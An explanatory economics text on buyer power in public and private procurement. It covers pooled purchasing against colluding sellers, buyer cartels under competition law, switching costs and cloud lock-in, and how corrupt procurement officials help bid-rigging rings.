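Under the US merger guidelines in force from 2010 to 2023, the agencies accepted that powerful buyers might make their own supplies or sponsor an entrant, but they did not presume that this made a merger harmless. They also considered whether the merged company could still raise prices for other customers. In the pipe example, the towns would still pay $24 despite the city's foundry option.

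The European Commission distinguished between large and small buyers in 1995, when the engineering companies ABB and Daimler-Benz wanted to combine their train businesses. According to Fumagalli and Motta, the Commission did not object to the part of the deal that covered German mainline trains. The only buyer was the national railway, Deutsche Bahn, which could put several orders out to tender at once and so make it worthwhile for foreign manufacturers to adapt their trains to German standards. The Commission did object to the part that covered local trains, where the buyers were 58 municipal transport companies whose separate orders were too small to attract a foreign manufacturer.

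## Does buying together help small buyers against colluding sellers?

Each of the 58 German transport companies was too small to attract a foreign train maker, but together they might have been large enough. *Coordination in the Fight Against Collusion* (Iossa, Loertscher and colleagues, 2023) cites research by Barkley on a case in which Mexico's government used joint buying against an actual cartel. The government's separate purchasing divisions had bought insulin through sealed first-price tenders with identical reserve prices, and four suppliers took turns winning at or just below the reserve price. The government ended the scheme by centralizing purchasing and removing restrictions on who could bid. The result is encouraging, but new bidders might have broken the cartel even if the divisions had kept buying separately.

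The most obvious benefit of a group is a larger order. Ten hospitals that each account for 5 percent of a drug's sales are usually too small to gain leverage by delaying their orders separately. In Snyder's model, they gain leverage if they wait together, even when they lose almost half the value with each period of delay.

A group of buyers can also afford expertise. A town that buys water pipe once a decade has little chance to learn what a cover bid looks like, while a central office can compare hundreds of tenders. *Pooled Procurement of Drugs in Low and Middle Income Countries* (Dubois, Lefouili and Straub, 2020) cites a study by Bandiera, Prat and Valletti which found that pooled purchasing in Italy reduced "passive waste", meaning waste that doesn't benefit any official.

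### Promising to buy from one seller

*Buyer groups as strategic commitments* (Dana, 2012) shows that even a small group can get a better price if it commits to buying only from one seller. Suppose two drug makers, A and B, each have costs of $17 a dose. One hospital thinks a dose of A's drug is worth $4 more than a dose of B's, and another thinks the reverse. If the hospitals buy separately, A can charge the first up to $21, because B can't profitably go below $17. B can charge the second up to $21 for the same reason.

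Now suppose the hospitals promise to buy only from whichever maker offers the pair the better deal. Their preferences cancel out, so competition brings the price down to $17. Each hospital saves $4 a dose. One of them gets a drug it values $4 less, so it is no worse off than before, and the other is $4 a dose better off.

The gain comes from the hospitals' different preferences. If both had preferred A's drug by $4, A could still have charged them $21. In Dana's model, buyers who can't pay each other therefore form groups that are indifferent as a whole between two sellers.

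Buying together works on sellers that compete but have loyal customers. Two makers colluding at $24 could also quote the group $24. If all the group's orders are the same size, the basic condition for collusion doesn't change.

A buyer group may gain nothing unless it promises to buy from only one seller. Jeon and Menicucci (2018), in *On the Unprofitability of Buyer Groups When Sellers Compete*, model a group that can buy from both sellers. Forming the group makes no difference if the sellers' unit costs are constant or falling. It leaves members worse off if unit costs rise with output and the sellers settle on the outcome that is best for them. When buyers are separate, a seller can try to win all of one buyer's business, which raises its costs only a little. To win all of a group's business, it has to supply every member at once, so rising unit costs make it less willing to try. With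 a single seller, by contrast, rising unit costs help a large buyer.

Chen and Li (2013), in *Group Buying Commitment and Sellers' Competitive Advantages*, find that committing to buy as a group helps buyers when competing products are of similar quality but can hurt them otherwise. Inderst and Shaffer, in *Retail mergers, buyer power and product variety*, add that suppliers may respond by making their products more alike, which leaves consumers with less choice.

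### A defense that no single buyer will pay for

A low reserve price can prevent collusion, but the buyer that sets it sometimes buys nothing as a result. If the same suppliers also serve other buyers, those buyers share the benefit without giving up any purchases. Iossa and colleagues ask when this leads separate buyers to tolerate collusion that a joint buyer would prevent.

In their model, two suppliers bid in two markets every period, in simultaneous sealed first-price tenders. Each supplier's cost changes at random from period to period but is the same in both markets, and only the supplier knows it. The colluding suppliers take one market each and swap every period. The supplier whose turn it is bids just under the reserve price. The other bids exactly the reserve price, so it still wins if its partner's cost is too high. If either cheats, they compete from then on.

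Suppose costs are equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100. Let h be the higher of the two reserve prices and l the lower, both as fractions of $100. Collusion then lasts if

**δ[(2 − δ)h³ + (2δ − 1)l³] / [6(1 − δ²)] ≥ h².**

The left-hand side is the value of continuing to collude, and the right-hand side is the most a supplier can gain by taking the better market when it is the other supplier's turn. If both markets have the same reserve price r, the condition simplifies to δ ≥ 6/(6 + r). These thresholds are lower than those in the earlier table of reserve prices because the buyers here hold a tender every period instead of every second period.

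Different reserve prices make collusion harder to sustain because lowering l makes future collusion less valuable without changing the immediate gain from cheating in the better market. The table applies the paper's formulas to suppliers with a discount factor of 0.95 and buyers that value the product at $100. A buyer's gain is the $100 value minus the price, or zero if it buys nothing.

| Reserve prices in the two markets | What the suppliers do | Chance of buying nothing | Buyer's average gain per tender |
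| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $50 and $50 | Collude | 25% | $37.50 |
| $42 and $42 | Collude | 33% | $38.50 |
| $31.50 and $31.50 | Compete | 47% | $37.40 |
| $44 and $32 | Compete | 31% and 46% | $41.30 and $37.70 |

A joint buyer would set reserves of $44 and $32 and make $39.50 on average. Separate buyers can't keep to this arrangement, because the one with the $32 reserve makes only $37.70. It would make $38.50 by raising its reserve to $42 and letting the suppliers collude. The other buyer then does best by doing the same.

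The buyers could solve this problem by sharing the gains. Preventing collusion is worth $2.80 a tender to the buyer with the $44 reserve and costs the other $0.80, so the first could compensate the second and still come out ahead. A purchasing group therefore needs a way to pay members that take on more than their share of the cost.

In this example, however, the advantage of buying jointly is small. The ordinary $50 reserve already prevents collusion when the discount factor is below 0.923. Between 0.923 and 0.948, separate buyers may still prevent it, though possibly with worse reserve prices than a joint buyer would choose. Between 0.948 and 0.954, a joint buyer would prevent collusion, but separate buyers are certain to tolerate it. If interest is the only reason to discount the future, this range corresponds to interest rates of about 4.8 to 5.5 percent per period. Above 0.954, even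 a joint buyer does better to tolerate collusion.

Combining both orders into one contract works better if each supplier can fill both. The suppliers then have only one market in which to take turns, and the one waiting its turn has little to lose immediately by cheating. The paper's formula for a single market implies that a $50 reserve prevents collusion up to a discount factor of about 0.958. At a discount factor of 0.95, the buyers would gain about $41.70 per order without setting an unusually low reserve.

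The model also assumes that buyers can set a reserve price forever and will go without the product if nobody meets it. Iossa and colleagues find that buyers who value the product more are more likely to tolerate collusion. A health service can't go without insulin in a third of its tenders, so finding new bidders is much more realistic for it than threatening to buy nothing.

### Evidence from pooled purchasing

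Dubois and colleagues studied prices for 40 drugs from 2015 to 2017, using data from seven countries, including three South African provinces and the Indian state of Kerala. They compared what different buyers in the same country paid for the same product, and adjusted for the possibility that governments centralize purchases of drugs that are cheaper anyway. Central public buyers paid about 15 percent less than private buyers. Public agencies that bought separately paid about the same as private buyers, which suggests that the discount didn't come merely from being a public buyer.

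The discount shrank as the sellers became more concentrated. Dubois and colleagues measured concentration by adding the squares of the sellers' market shares, which gives 50 percent for two equal sellers. In their preferred estimate, which adjusts for governments' choices, the discount disappeared at 46 percent. Without that adjustment, it disappeared at 87 percent, so the cutoff is uncertain.

*Procurement Institutions and Essential Drug Supply in Low and Middle-Income Countries* (Wang and Zahur, 2024) studies drug purchases by 106 countries from 2007 to 2017. The Global Fund, which finances programs against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, paid for all of these purchases. It also runs an international purchasing pool that countries can join. Wang and Zahur compared the prices a country paid for the same drug when it changed how it bought it. The table shows their estimates of how much less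 buyers paid through a pool than directly from manufacturers.

| Type of purchase | Saving through the Global Fund's pool | Saving through a national pool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 30% | 10% (not significant) |
| Countries buying little of the drug | 43% | 2% (not significant) |
| Countries buying a lot of the drug | 22% | 23% |
| More concentrated sellers | 37% | None |
| Less concentrated sellers | 20% | 15% |

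In both studies, national pools did little against concentrated sellers. An international pool may do better because losing its business would hurt even a dominant manufacturer. The size of individual orders explains little of the saving, since orders through the Global Fund's pool were only about 8 percent larger than direct ones. The pool's main advantage seems to be negotiating prices for many countries at once.

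Neither study measured collusion, and buyers who pool their purchases can also bargain down the price charged by a single seller, which has nobody to collude with. The results are therefore better evidence that pooling helps against expensive suppliers in general than that it helps against cartels.

Orders through the Global Fund's pool also took about 105 days longer than direct purchases, which took 132 days on average, partly because collecting enough orders to qualify for lower prices takes time. But the share of deliveries that arrived late fell by 26 percentage points. Wang and Zahur cite a study of Italian medical devices by Clark and co-authors, which found that central purchasing lowered prices but increased delays.

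Hospital purchasing groups in the United States have a less convincing record. A 2002 GAO pilot study of pacemakers and safety needles in one metropolitan area found that hospitals using a group's contract often paid more than hospitals that negotiated for themselves. The study was small, but its result fits Jeon and Menicucci's theory. Members of these groups could usually buy elsewhere, and a group that can't promise a supplier its members' business has little to offer in return for a discount.

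Several large Dutch health insurers could make such a promise. In 2008 they began paying only for the cheapest version of many generic drugs, and manufacturers cut some list prices by up to about 90 percent. The actual savings were smaller because pharmacies had already been getting discounts off those list prices and keeping them. New Zealand's drug-buying agency, Pharmac, goes further and often gives one manufacturer nearly the whole national market for a generic drug for several years.

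### Losing suppliers and members

A tender for a whole national market can lead losing suppliers to leave that market. In the earlier example with random costs, the average price rises from $50 to $66.67 when the number of suppliers falls from three to two. A national tender that lowers the price to $45 but drives out one of three suppliers may therefore cost more in the long run. Losing a supplier also leaves the country with fewer alternatives if the winner's factory has to close.

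UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, buys vaccines for many poorer countries. It reported in 2002 that 10 of 14 manufacturers had stopped making some or all of the traditional vaccines between 1998 and 2001, and shortages followed. Low prices were part of the reason, but rich countries were also switching to newer vaccines that poorer countries couldn't afford. UNICEF later made more use of long-term contracts and deliberately bought from several manufacturers. Split awards address the same problem of losing suppliers, because the buyer pays extra to keep a second one bidding.

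A group can also lose its members. In the hospital example, suppose the group chooses drug A. Maker B can then offer the second hospital its preferred drug at a little over $17, and the hospital gains almost $4 a dose by leaving. If it leaves, the group can no longer promise maker A both orders. Adding buyers with poor credit can also raise the price for the whole group, according to Brazilian evidence from Barbosa and Fiuza that Dubois and colleagues cite.

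The group's managers may not want the lowest price. American hospital purchasing groups get much of their income from supplier fees, usually set as a percentage of sales. With a 3 percent fee, a group earns $3 on a $100 purchase but $2.40 if it negotiates the price down to $80. Groups often pass part of these fees on to their members, which reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it.

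### Do buyers outside the group pay more?

Critics of buyer power worry that a discount for a large buyer or group will raise prices for other buyers, as pushing down one side of a waterbed raises the other. In the simplest version of this "waterbed effect", suppliers recover their lost profits by charging small buyers more. This is hard to believe, because a supplier that could profitably charge small buyers more should have done so already.

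Inderst and Valletti developed a better version, which relies on competition between buyers. Suppose a builders' merchant sells 6,000 tons of pipe a year. With the foundry costs from the earlier example, it could supply itself for $22 a ton, so its suppliers can't charge it more than that. Now its competitors form a purchasing group, cut their prices and take a third of its sales. The merchant would have to spread the fixed cost of a foundry over only 4,000 tons, so supplying itself would cost $24.50 a ton. The suppliers can then charge it their full price of $24.

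Other models predict that when some buyers combine, prices also fall on purchases made separately. In Snyder's model of colluding sellers, a merger between two buyers lowers the price for the other buyers too. In the model by Dubois and colleagues, central purchasing of some drugs lowers the prices of competing drugs that buyers still purchase separately. The UK Competition Commission's 2008 grocery inquiry looked for a waterbed effect, in which lower prices for large buyers raise prices for smaller ones, and found no convincing evidence of it.

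The risk seems real where group members compete with outsiders for customers, as shops do. Inderst and Valletti's argument does not imply that a town is harmed when other towns buy their pipe together, because towns do not compete for customers in this way.

### Where joint purchasing becomes a buyer cartel

In a buyer cartel, buyers that appear to act separately secretly agree on what they will pay. The American Antitrust Institute's *The New Kid on the Block* (2008) explains that American law allows firms to use their buyer power but treats buyer cartels as a serious offense. It recommends keeping criminal prosecution of them a high priority.

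The European Commission's 2023 guidelines distinguish joint purchasing from a buyer cartel mainly by how the buyers deal with suppliers. A joint purchasing group should make clear to suppliers that it negotiates for its members, and the members should buy on the terms it agrees. A written agreement on how the group works also helps. If each buyer negotiates for itself while secretly coordinating with the others on price, the Commission will normally treat the arrangement as a cartel, even if the buyers are small. In 2020 it fined three companies €260 million for coordinating this way when buying ethylene, a chemical used to make plastics.

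An open group can still break the law if it is too powerful. Under the European guidelines, harm is considered unlikely if the members together have no more than 15 percent of both the market where they buy and the market where they sell. The US Supreme Court held in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985) that purchasing cooperatives are not automatically illegal. American guidelines for health care used to protect most groups that bought less than 35 percent of a product's total sales, if the cost of those joint purchases was less than 20 percent of each competing member's revenue. The antitrust agencies withdrew those guidelines in 2023, so groups are now less certain about what is safe.

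Authorities have good reason to watch closely when competing retailers buy as a group. Doyle and Han show in *Cartelization Through Buyer Groups* how such a group can agree to pay its suppliers high prices, which gives every member a reason to charge consumers more. The suppliers then return the extra money through rebates. Each retailer is tempted to secretly buy from a cheaper supplier, so the group may require its members to buy only through it or to buy a minimum amount. The same rules could help an honest group keep its promise to a supplier, so an authority can't tell from the rules alone whether a group is colluding.

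Suspecting sellers of collusion doesn't entitle buyers to form a secret cartel of their own. But public bodies in the European Union have somewhat more freedom than retailers. The EU's highest court decided in *FENIN* (2006) that competition law did not apply to purchasing by Spanish public health bodies, because they used what they bought to provide a public service rather than to compete in a market.

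## How do switching costs and dependence weaken a buyer?

A city or purchasing group that could choose among five suppliers before signing a contract may realistically have only one a year later. The economist Oliver Williamson called this the "fundamental transformation" in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). Once the contract starts, the buyer and the winning supplier invest in equipment, records and skills that are worth much less with anyone else. The losing bidders can't match these investments at renewal.

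Williamson described how Oakland, California, awarded a cable television franchise in 1970 to the company that bid the lowest monthly price. When the company fell behind schedule and asked for easier terms, the city relaxed the contract rather than look for a replacement.

A buyer's switching cost is what it loses by moving from one supplier to another. A water department that changes its billing software, for example, has to convert years of customer records and retrain its staff. A buyer is locked in when its switching costs are high enough to weaken its threat to leave.

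The current supplier also knows more than its rivals about the job. Suppose running the billing system costs any supplier either $90,000 or $110,000 a year, with equal probability, and only the current supplier has learned which. If a rival offers to do it for the average, $100,000, the current supplier will beat that offer when the true cost is $90,000 and let the rival win when it is $110,000, leaving the rival to lose $10,000 a year. A rival that understands this won't offer less than $110,000, so the city pays about that much even if the true cost is $90,000 and switching suppliers costs nothing.

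### When does an early discount repay the buyer?

Suppliers compete to lock in customers because they know locked-in customers are valuable. Paul Klemperer analyzed this competition with a two-period model in *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs* (1987).

Suppose the city needs billing software for two years and signs for one year at a time. Two suppliers can each provide it for a known cost of $100,000 a year, and switching would cost the city $30,000. In the second year the rival can't bid below $100,000 without losing money, so the current supplier can charge up to $130,000. Both suppliers foresee this $30,000 profit, and in the first year they bid the price down to $70,000 to win it. The city pays $200,000 in total, as it would if switching were free.

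If c is the annual cost, s is the switching cost and δ is the discount factor, the first-year price is c − δs and the second-year price is c + s. If the buyer discounts the future at the same rate as the suppliers, its first-year saving of δs equals the present value of the s it overpays in the second year.

However, the discount often falls short. The table leaves out interest except in the fourth row, where the suppliers are short of cash and value next year's profit at half its face value.

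| Situation | First year | Second year | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switching is free | $100,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Switching costs $30,000, with full competition at the start | $70,000 | $130,000 | $200,000 |
| The city rejects bids below $85,000 | $85,000 | $130,000 | $215,000 |
| Suppliers are short of cash | $85,000 | $130,000 | $215,000 |
| Suppliers avoid bidding below cost | $100,000 | $130,000 | $230,000 |
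| The switching cost unexpectedly doubles | $70,000 | $160,000 | $230,000 |

A minimum price can disrupt a cartel, but it has a drawback when buyers are likely to become locked in. Even a full discount may do the buyer little good if one official takes credit for the cheap first year and a successor has to find the money for the second year.

Switching costs can also be pure waste. If several new suppliers can do the job for $60,000 by the second year, the city should switch, but switching will cost it $30,000. Suppliers that foresaw this would not have offered a first-year discount, because they could not have expected to keep the city as a customer.

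In *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007), a survey of the theory, Joseph Farrell and Klemperer accept that competition for new customers can adequately replace competition at renewal, but conclude that lock-in more often weakens competition overall. In *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?* (2009), however, Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi estimated how reluctant shoppers were to change brands of packaged groceries and calculated that this reluctance lowered prices. Because a grocery shopper's switching costs are small, the result may not apply to a city's billing records.

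### Does lock-in help sellers collude?

Switching costs make cheating on a collusive agreement less profitable, but they also make it harder to punish.

Suppose two suppliers each charge one city $150,000 a year and spend $100,000 serving it. If switching were free, a supplier could win the other's city by charging it slightly less than $150,000, which would raise the supplier's profit from $50,000 to about $100,000 for a year. If switching costs the city $30,000, the supplier must charge less than $120,000 to win it, so its profit rises to only about $70,000.

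Switching costs also weaken the punishment for cheating. In the basic model, a price war leaves suppliers with no profit. With switching costs, each supplier can still charge its own city somewhat more than cost, though the markup is limited because the rival will go below cost to win a captive customer. These two effects balance when each city is worth a total of $30,000 to its supplier over the rest of the war. A cheater that has won both cities therefore starts the price war with $60,000 of future profit.

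If m is the collusive profit per city each year, collusion holds if

**m/(1 − δ) ≥ 2m − s + 2δs.**

The term −s is the reduction in the gain from cheating, and 2δs is the profit that remains in the price war. At δ = 0.5 they cancel, and both sides equal 2m. The threshold for collusion is therefore 0.5 for any switching cost, provided the collusive price is higher than the price in a price war. With N suppliers, the threshold stays at 1 − 1/N.

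Switching costs can make collusion easier or harder, depending on the model's assumptions. A. Jorge Padilla's *Revisiting Dynamic Duopoly with Consumer Switching Costs* (1995) found that they made collusion harder, because weaker punishment mattered more than the smaller gain from cheating. Farrell and Klemperer point out that this model leaves out one way switching costs could help colluders. Sellers could use them to tell which customers to leave alone, and so divide the market without discussing it. Farrell and Klemperer considered it an open question whether switching costs help tacit collusion, though many people expect them to.

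Lock-in also makes poaching easier to notice. Suppose a supplier has 1,000 customers and normally loses 1 percent of them a year. If it loses 20 instead of 10, it has good reason to suspect a rival, because chance alone would cause a loss that large in only about 0.3 percent of years. If it normally lost a third of its customers each year, ten extra departures would be weak evidence of poaching, because chance alone would cause at least ten extra in more than a quarter of years.

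This advantage is probably greatest for an organized cartel that has already allocated its customers. Its members can make a cheater pay compensation, so they don't need to win customers back in a price war, which is usually the only punishment available to tacit colluders. New customers are a problem for both kinds of colluders, because these customers have no supplier to leave and become captive once they sign. A fast-growing market therefore gives sellers more reason to cheat.

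Evidence on how switching costs affect prices is easier to find than evidence on how they affect collusion. Until May 1993, an American business that changed its toll-free telephone provider had to give up its number. V. Brian Viard (2007), in *Do Switching Costs Make Markets More or Less Competitive?*, found that AT&T lowered its prices once customers could take their numbers with them. That is good evidence that lock-in had kept prices up, but AT&T could charge captive customers more without colluding.

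### Cloud computing

Fewer than 1 percent of British cloud customers change provider each year, according to the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025). Cloud providers rent out computing power, storage and software tools. UK customers spent £10.5 billion on these services in 2024. Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) each had 30 to 40 percent of the market for basic infrastructure in Britain and the European Economic Area, and Google had 5 to 10 percent.

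The low switching rate could simply mean that customers were satisfied, but the CMA also found that moving was difficult. Providers charged "egress fees" for transferring data out, which burdened small customers and those with a lot of stored data the most. Each provider's services had different features and interfaces, so customers who switched had to adapt their programs, and their staff's skills didn't transfer easily.

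Microsoft and AWS had also earned returns well above their cost of capital for years. Cloud providers offer discounts, including free credits, to attract customers, but these returns suggest that the discounts have not given back all the profit from lock-in. The CMA calculated that if prices were 5 percent above the competitive level, British customers would pay about £500 million a year more.

The CMA blamed the companies' individual market power, not collusion between them. But it also found that egress fees gave providers less reason to compete for each other's customers, which is relevant to collusion.

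The inquiry recommended that the CMA's board prioritize investigations that could lead to binding rules for Microsoft's and AWS's cloud services. The board chose a voluntary approach instead, set out in the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026). Both companies agreed to drop egress fees for British customers who switch, even if they move only one service, and to give them at least 180 days to finish, up from 60 at Microsoft and 90 at AWS. They also agreed to charge no more than cost for transfers by customers who use several clouds, and to link their data centers directly to each other's and Google's.

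Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* that by October 2026 both companies had dropped the switching fees and begun linking their data centers to rivals'. The regulator still wanted them to make it easier to manage logins across clouds and to move systems from one cloud to another. In November it asked developers for evidence on both problems, according to the CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026). It plans another progress check in spring 2027 and could still open a full cloud investigation.

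Microsoft's software licenses are a separate obstacle. Microsoft charges AWS and Google much more for some of its business software than it charges customers on its own cloud. A customer that depends on this software may find a rival's cloud more expensive even if moving there is free. In March the CMA had seen no material progress on licensing. In October it proposed giving Microsoft "strategic market status" in business software, which would let the regulator impose rules on the company. The CMA expects a final decision by February 2027, according to Stanciuc.

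Article 29 of the European Union's Data Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 6 (Art. 23 - 31)*, has limited switching charges to the provider's direct costs since January 2024 and bans them from January 12, 2027. The ban covers fees for moving data to another provider or to the customer's own computers. Nordqvist (2026) explains in *EU cloud switching fees end in January* that customers can still face ordinary service fees, charges for transferring data while using two providers in parallel, and the cost of their own migration work.

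Providers can also charge compensation for ending a contract early, but they must disclose it before the customer signs, according to *Switching charge*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Customers can take complaints to a dispute settlement body, which must decide within 90 days. However, its decision binds only parties that agreed to this beforehand, according to the Data Act's official text on EUR-Lex. Some of these rules may change, because a pending EU package would amend the act, according to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026).

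Banning transfer fees removes only part of the switching cost. If $5,000 of the city's $30,000 switching cost were a transfer fee, a ban would reduce its supplier's maximum overcharge from $30,000 to $25,000. The remaining cost is mostly engineering work. The CMA expects AI coding agents to reduce this work, "at least to a degree", which could eventually help customers more than the fee ban does.

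### Keeping a way out

A buyer can reduce its switching costs by choosing open standards, which any supplier may use, and by requiring its supplier to return data in a format that others can read. The OECD recommends specifying what a product must do instead of naming a brand or design, which leaves room for substitutes. But standards usually cover the features that products share, and a buyer may want features that only one supplier offers. Exported data is also of limited use if the programs that process it run only on the old system.

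Lower switching costs may also mean smaller discounts at the start. In the example with full competition, the city pays $200,000 either way, so making it easier to leave saves nothing. It does save money when the early discount was too small.

If a product can't work with other suppliers' equipment, the OECD advises putting its whole life cycle out to tender, including maintenance and spare parts. The city could ask for a price covering both years, and competition would bring it down to $200,000 even if the suppliers refused to bid below cost in any single year. But the buyer has to know what it will need. A supplier can bid low and then charge heavily for changes, or deliver less than it promised, as in Oakland. A buyer can limit this risk by agreeing in advance on prices for likely changes and requiring the supplier to help with any later move to a competitor.

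The best contract length depends on how hard it is to switch suppliers. If rivals never bid below cost, the current supplier can add $30,000 at each renewal, or $30,000 a year with one-year contracts but only $6,000 a year with five-year contracts. But a long contract also gives the buyer more time to become dependent on the supplier. Short contracts make more sense when switching is cheap. A buyer that is unsure can ask for a short contract that only it can extend, at a price fixed from the start, though suppliers will charge for that option.

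Framework agreements, which set suppliers and terms for future purchases, can lock in public bodies if they may buy only from the approved firms. Cloud customers often commit to spending a certain amount with one provider in return for a discount. The CMA found that these commitments were not harming competition, because rivals could profitably compete against them.

A buyer that is already locked in can promise to accept the lowest bid at renewal, ignoring its own switching costs. Suppose a city would have to spend $30,000 to switch suppliers, and rivals bid $100,000 for the job. The promise forces the current supplier to bid $100,000 too, and the city may never need to switch. But if a rival bids $99,000, the city has to spend $30,000 to save $1,000, so suppliers may doubt that it would keep its promise. The city can also give all bidders the records they need to estimate the cost of the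 job, which removes the current supplier's information advantage.

Routinely using a second supplier makes a buyer's threat to leave its main supplier more believable, because the buyer's staff already know how to work with the second one. Like a split award, this usually costs more than giving one supplier everything. Large cloud customers use several providers more often than small ones do, but they still tend to spend most of their money with one. A second provider that only stores backups adds little leverage when the main contract comes up for renewal. The buyer needs to run some important work on the second provider and occasionally practice moving more there.

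A public buyer that divides a purchase into lots can keep several suppliers active by capping how many lots one firm may win. The OECD normally advises against such caps but accepts that they can protect future competition where switching costs are high.

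## What if the buyer's own agent sides with the sellers?

A city council relies on an engineer or purchasing officer to read the bids for its water pipe. That person knows far more about pipe than the council does, and a supplier may find it cheaper to win them over than to beat its competitors.

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole 1985) illustrates the problem with an owner, a worker and a production engineer. The engineer inspects a sample of the worker's output and tells the owner how many pieces were faulty. If the owner can see every payment, he can get honest reports at little cost. He pays the engineer a fixed wage, so the engineer gains nothing by lying, and pays the worker according to the report.

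If the worker can secretly reward the engineer, paying the engineer a fixed wage no longer works. The two do best if the engineer reports few faults and they share the worker's higher pay. If the owner has no other information about quality, the reports become worthless and the owner might as well not employ an engineer. In theory, the owner could make the engineer bear all the financial gains and losses, but few employees could afford that risk.

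The reward is often something other than cash. Tirole mentions defense contractors that hire the officials they dealt with or take the blame for the government's mistakes. Even if the government notices the favor, it can't prove much, because the contractor can say it hired the official for their talent.

### What honesty costs

Suppose a city needs 1,000 tons of pipe from a supplier whose cost is either $17 or $22 a ton. Without evidence that the cost is low, the city has to offer $22 a ton to be sure of getting the pipe. The city's engineer sometimes finds such evidence and can hide it but not invent it.

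If the cost is $17, hiding the evidence is worth $5,000 to the supplier. Suppose the supplier can repay the engineer only with clumsy favors that cost it $2 for every $1 of benefit to the engineer. The largest possible bribe is then worth $2,500 to the engineer, so the city can secure honesty by paying $2,500 for the evidence. In general, it needs

**reward for disclosure ≥ supplier's gain from secrecy ÷ supplier's cost per $1 of benefit to the agent.**

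The city can pay a smaller reward if the supplier gains less by hiding low costs. Suppose it refunds half of the supplier's costs and adds a fixed $11 a ton. A supplier with costs of $22 still breaks even, but one with costs of $17 now makes $2.50 a ton instead of $5. The necessary reward falls to $1,250. However, a supplier that cuts its costs by a dollar a ton now keeps only 50 cents of it, so it has less reason to look for savings.

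### An official who grades the bids

When a buyer cares about more than price, someone has to judge quality, and published scoring rules don't remove this discretion. *Auction Design and Favoritism* (Laffont and Tirole, 1989) describes how American electric utilities chose among outside power producers. Virginia Power gave economic factors 70 percent of the weight, while Boston Edison gave price 25 percent and some related factors a little more. The utilities also decided for themselves how reputable a bidder was or how likely it was to go bankrupt.

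In Laffont and Tirole's model, an official may learn which of two suppliers offers better quality. If nobody can verify the official's opinion, the buyer should ignore it and treat both suppliers alike, even though an honest opinion would be useful.

The buyer can do better if the official has verifiable evidence and could collude with only one of the suppliers. If the other supplier is at least as efficient, the buyer should choose it unless the official produces evidence in favor of the first. The official then gains nothing by withholding evidence, and the buyer loses nothing from the threat of collusion. Laffont and Tirole were thinking of the European authorities, who depended on national governments to assess foreign bidders. In most member countries, domestic firms were winning over 95 percent of government contracts.

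In *Competitive procurement with corruption*, Burguet and Che (2004) model two suppliers who can each offer the buyer's official a bribe along with a bid. The official exaggerates, up to some limit, the quality of whichever supplier offers the larger bribe.

Suppose two suppliers with costs of $17 and $19 a ton offer a city the same quality. With an honest official, the $17 supplier wins at $19. If the official can make a bid look 50 cents better than it is, the $17 supplier can still be sure of winning by bidding $18.50. Its rival can't bid below $19 without losing money, and the official can make that bid look no better than $18.50. So the city pays 50 cents less than it would with an honest official.

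This benefit disappears if the official has more power. If the official can exaggerate by $2, the cheaper supplier would have to bid $17 to be certain of winning and would make no profit. It does better to bid higher and risk losing, so the more expensive supplier sometimes wins. Bribery also weakens price competition, and the buyer may lose more than the official receives. Even the cheaper supplier can be better off than with an honest official.

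Burguet and Che recommend giving quality less weight than the buyer thinks it deserves. Halving the weight halves the damage that an agent's false praise can do. But giving quality less weight also weakens the protection that judging quality provides against rings.

### An official who lets a bidder try again

A corrupt official can secretly sell a supplier a second chance to bid, which a right of last refusal grants openly. In *Corruption and Competition in Procurement Auctions*, Compte, Lambert-Mogiliansky and Verdier (2005) point out that suppliers will add the expected bribe to their prices, but find that the more important effect of corruption is to help suppliers collude.

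The basic model of collusion shows how this can work. Normally, one of N equal suppliers that undercuts the others takes the whole collusive profit π once before they can respond. Now suppose that, with probability r, the official shows the low bid to another supplier and lets it bid slightly less. Undercutting brings in only (1 − r)π on average, so collusion holds if

π/[N(1 − δ)] ≥ (1 − r)π, or **δ ≥ 1 − 1/[N(1 − r)].**

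With five suppliers, the threshold falls from 0.8 with an honest official to 0.6 if the official keeps half of all low bids from winning. If the official stops 80 percent of them, the threshold falls to zero, so even suppliers that never expect to meet again can collude. The official can take the contract away from an undercutter before the city signs it, so the suppliers don't need the threat of a future price war.

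The overcharge can be much larger than the bribe. If pipe costs $17 a ton to make and the suppliers all bid the $25 reserve price, the city overpays by $8 a ton, even if the winner pays the official only $1 a ton. Cutting the bribe to 50 cents would leave the suppliers with more of the money.

The OECD's *Competition and Corruption in Public Procurement* (2026) summarizes this research and says that limiting the size of bribes or tightening controls on officials often fails. It describes making bribery harder for firms, or attracting firms with no corrupt connections, as more promising. A supplier that can't revise its bid has to offer a serious price the first time.

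Lambert-Mogiliansky and Sonin (2005), in *Collusive market-sharing and corruption in procurement*, also find that a corrupt official can enforce a deal between suppliers. Collusion makes the official's discretion more valuable, so corruption and collusion reinforce each other.

An official can also help a ring before the bidding. A ring whose members take turns winning has difficulty when costs or the buyer's needs change. Lambert Mogiliansky and Kosenok (2008), in *Fine-tailored for the Cartel*, show that an official can solve this problem by adjusting the selection criteria, so the ring can keep a simple rotation.

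In *Corruption and Renegotiation in Procurement*, Arozamena, Ganuza and Weinschelbaum (2025) consider a bribe to the official who monitors the contract after the award. The favored supplier gets better treatment if the contract is renegotiated. It could therefore bid low and recover the money in the renegotiation, and the tender would look competitive.

### Bribery and bid rigging in practice

Operation Ill Wind, an American investigation of defense purchasing in 1988, uncovered several of these methods. According to Burguet and Che, officials had leaked engineering requirements and competitors' bids and had changed procedures to suit particular firms. Sometimes an official only had to add a few lines to a contract to require equipment that one company made. The investigation led to the conviction of 46 people and six companies and to $190 million in fines and penalties.

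Those figures don't show how much the government overpaid. Burguet and Che also report a more direct comparison from an Italian judge in the "clean hands" bribery investigations of the 1990s. Subways cost $227 million per kilometer to build in 1991 and $97 million after the crackdown. The cost of city rail links fell from $54 million per kilometer to $26 million.

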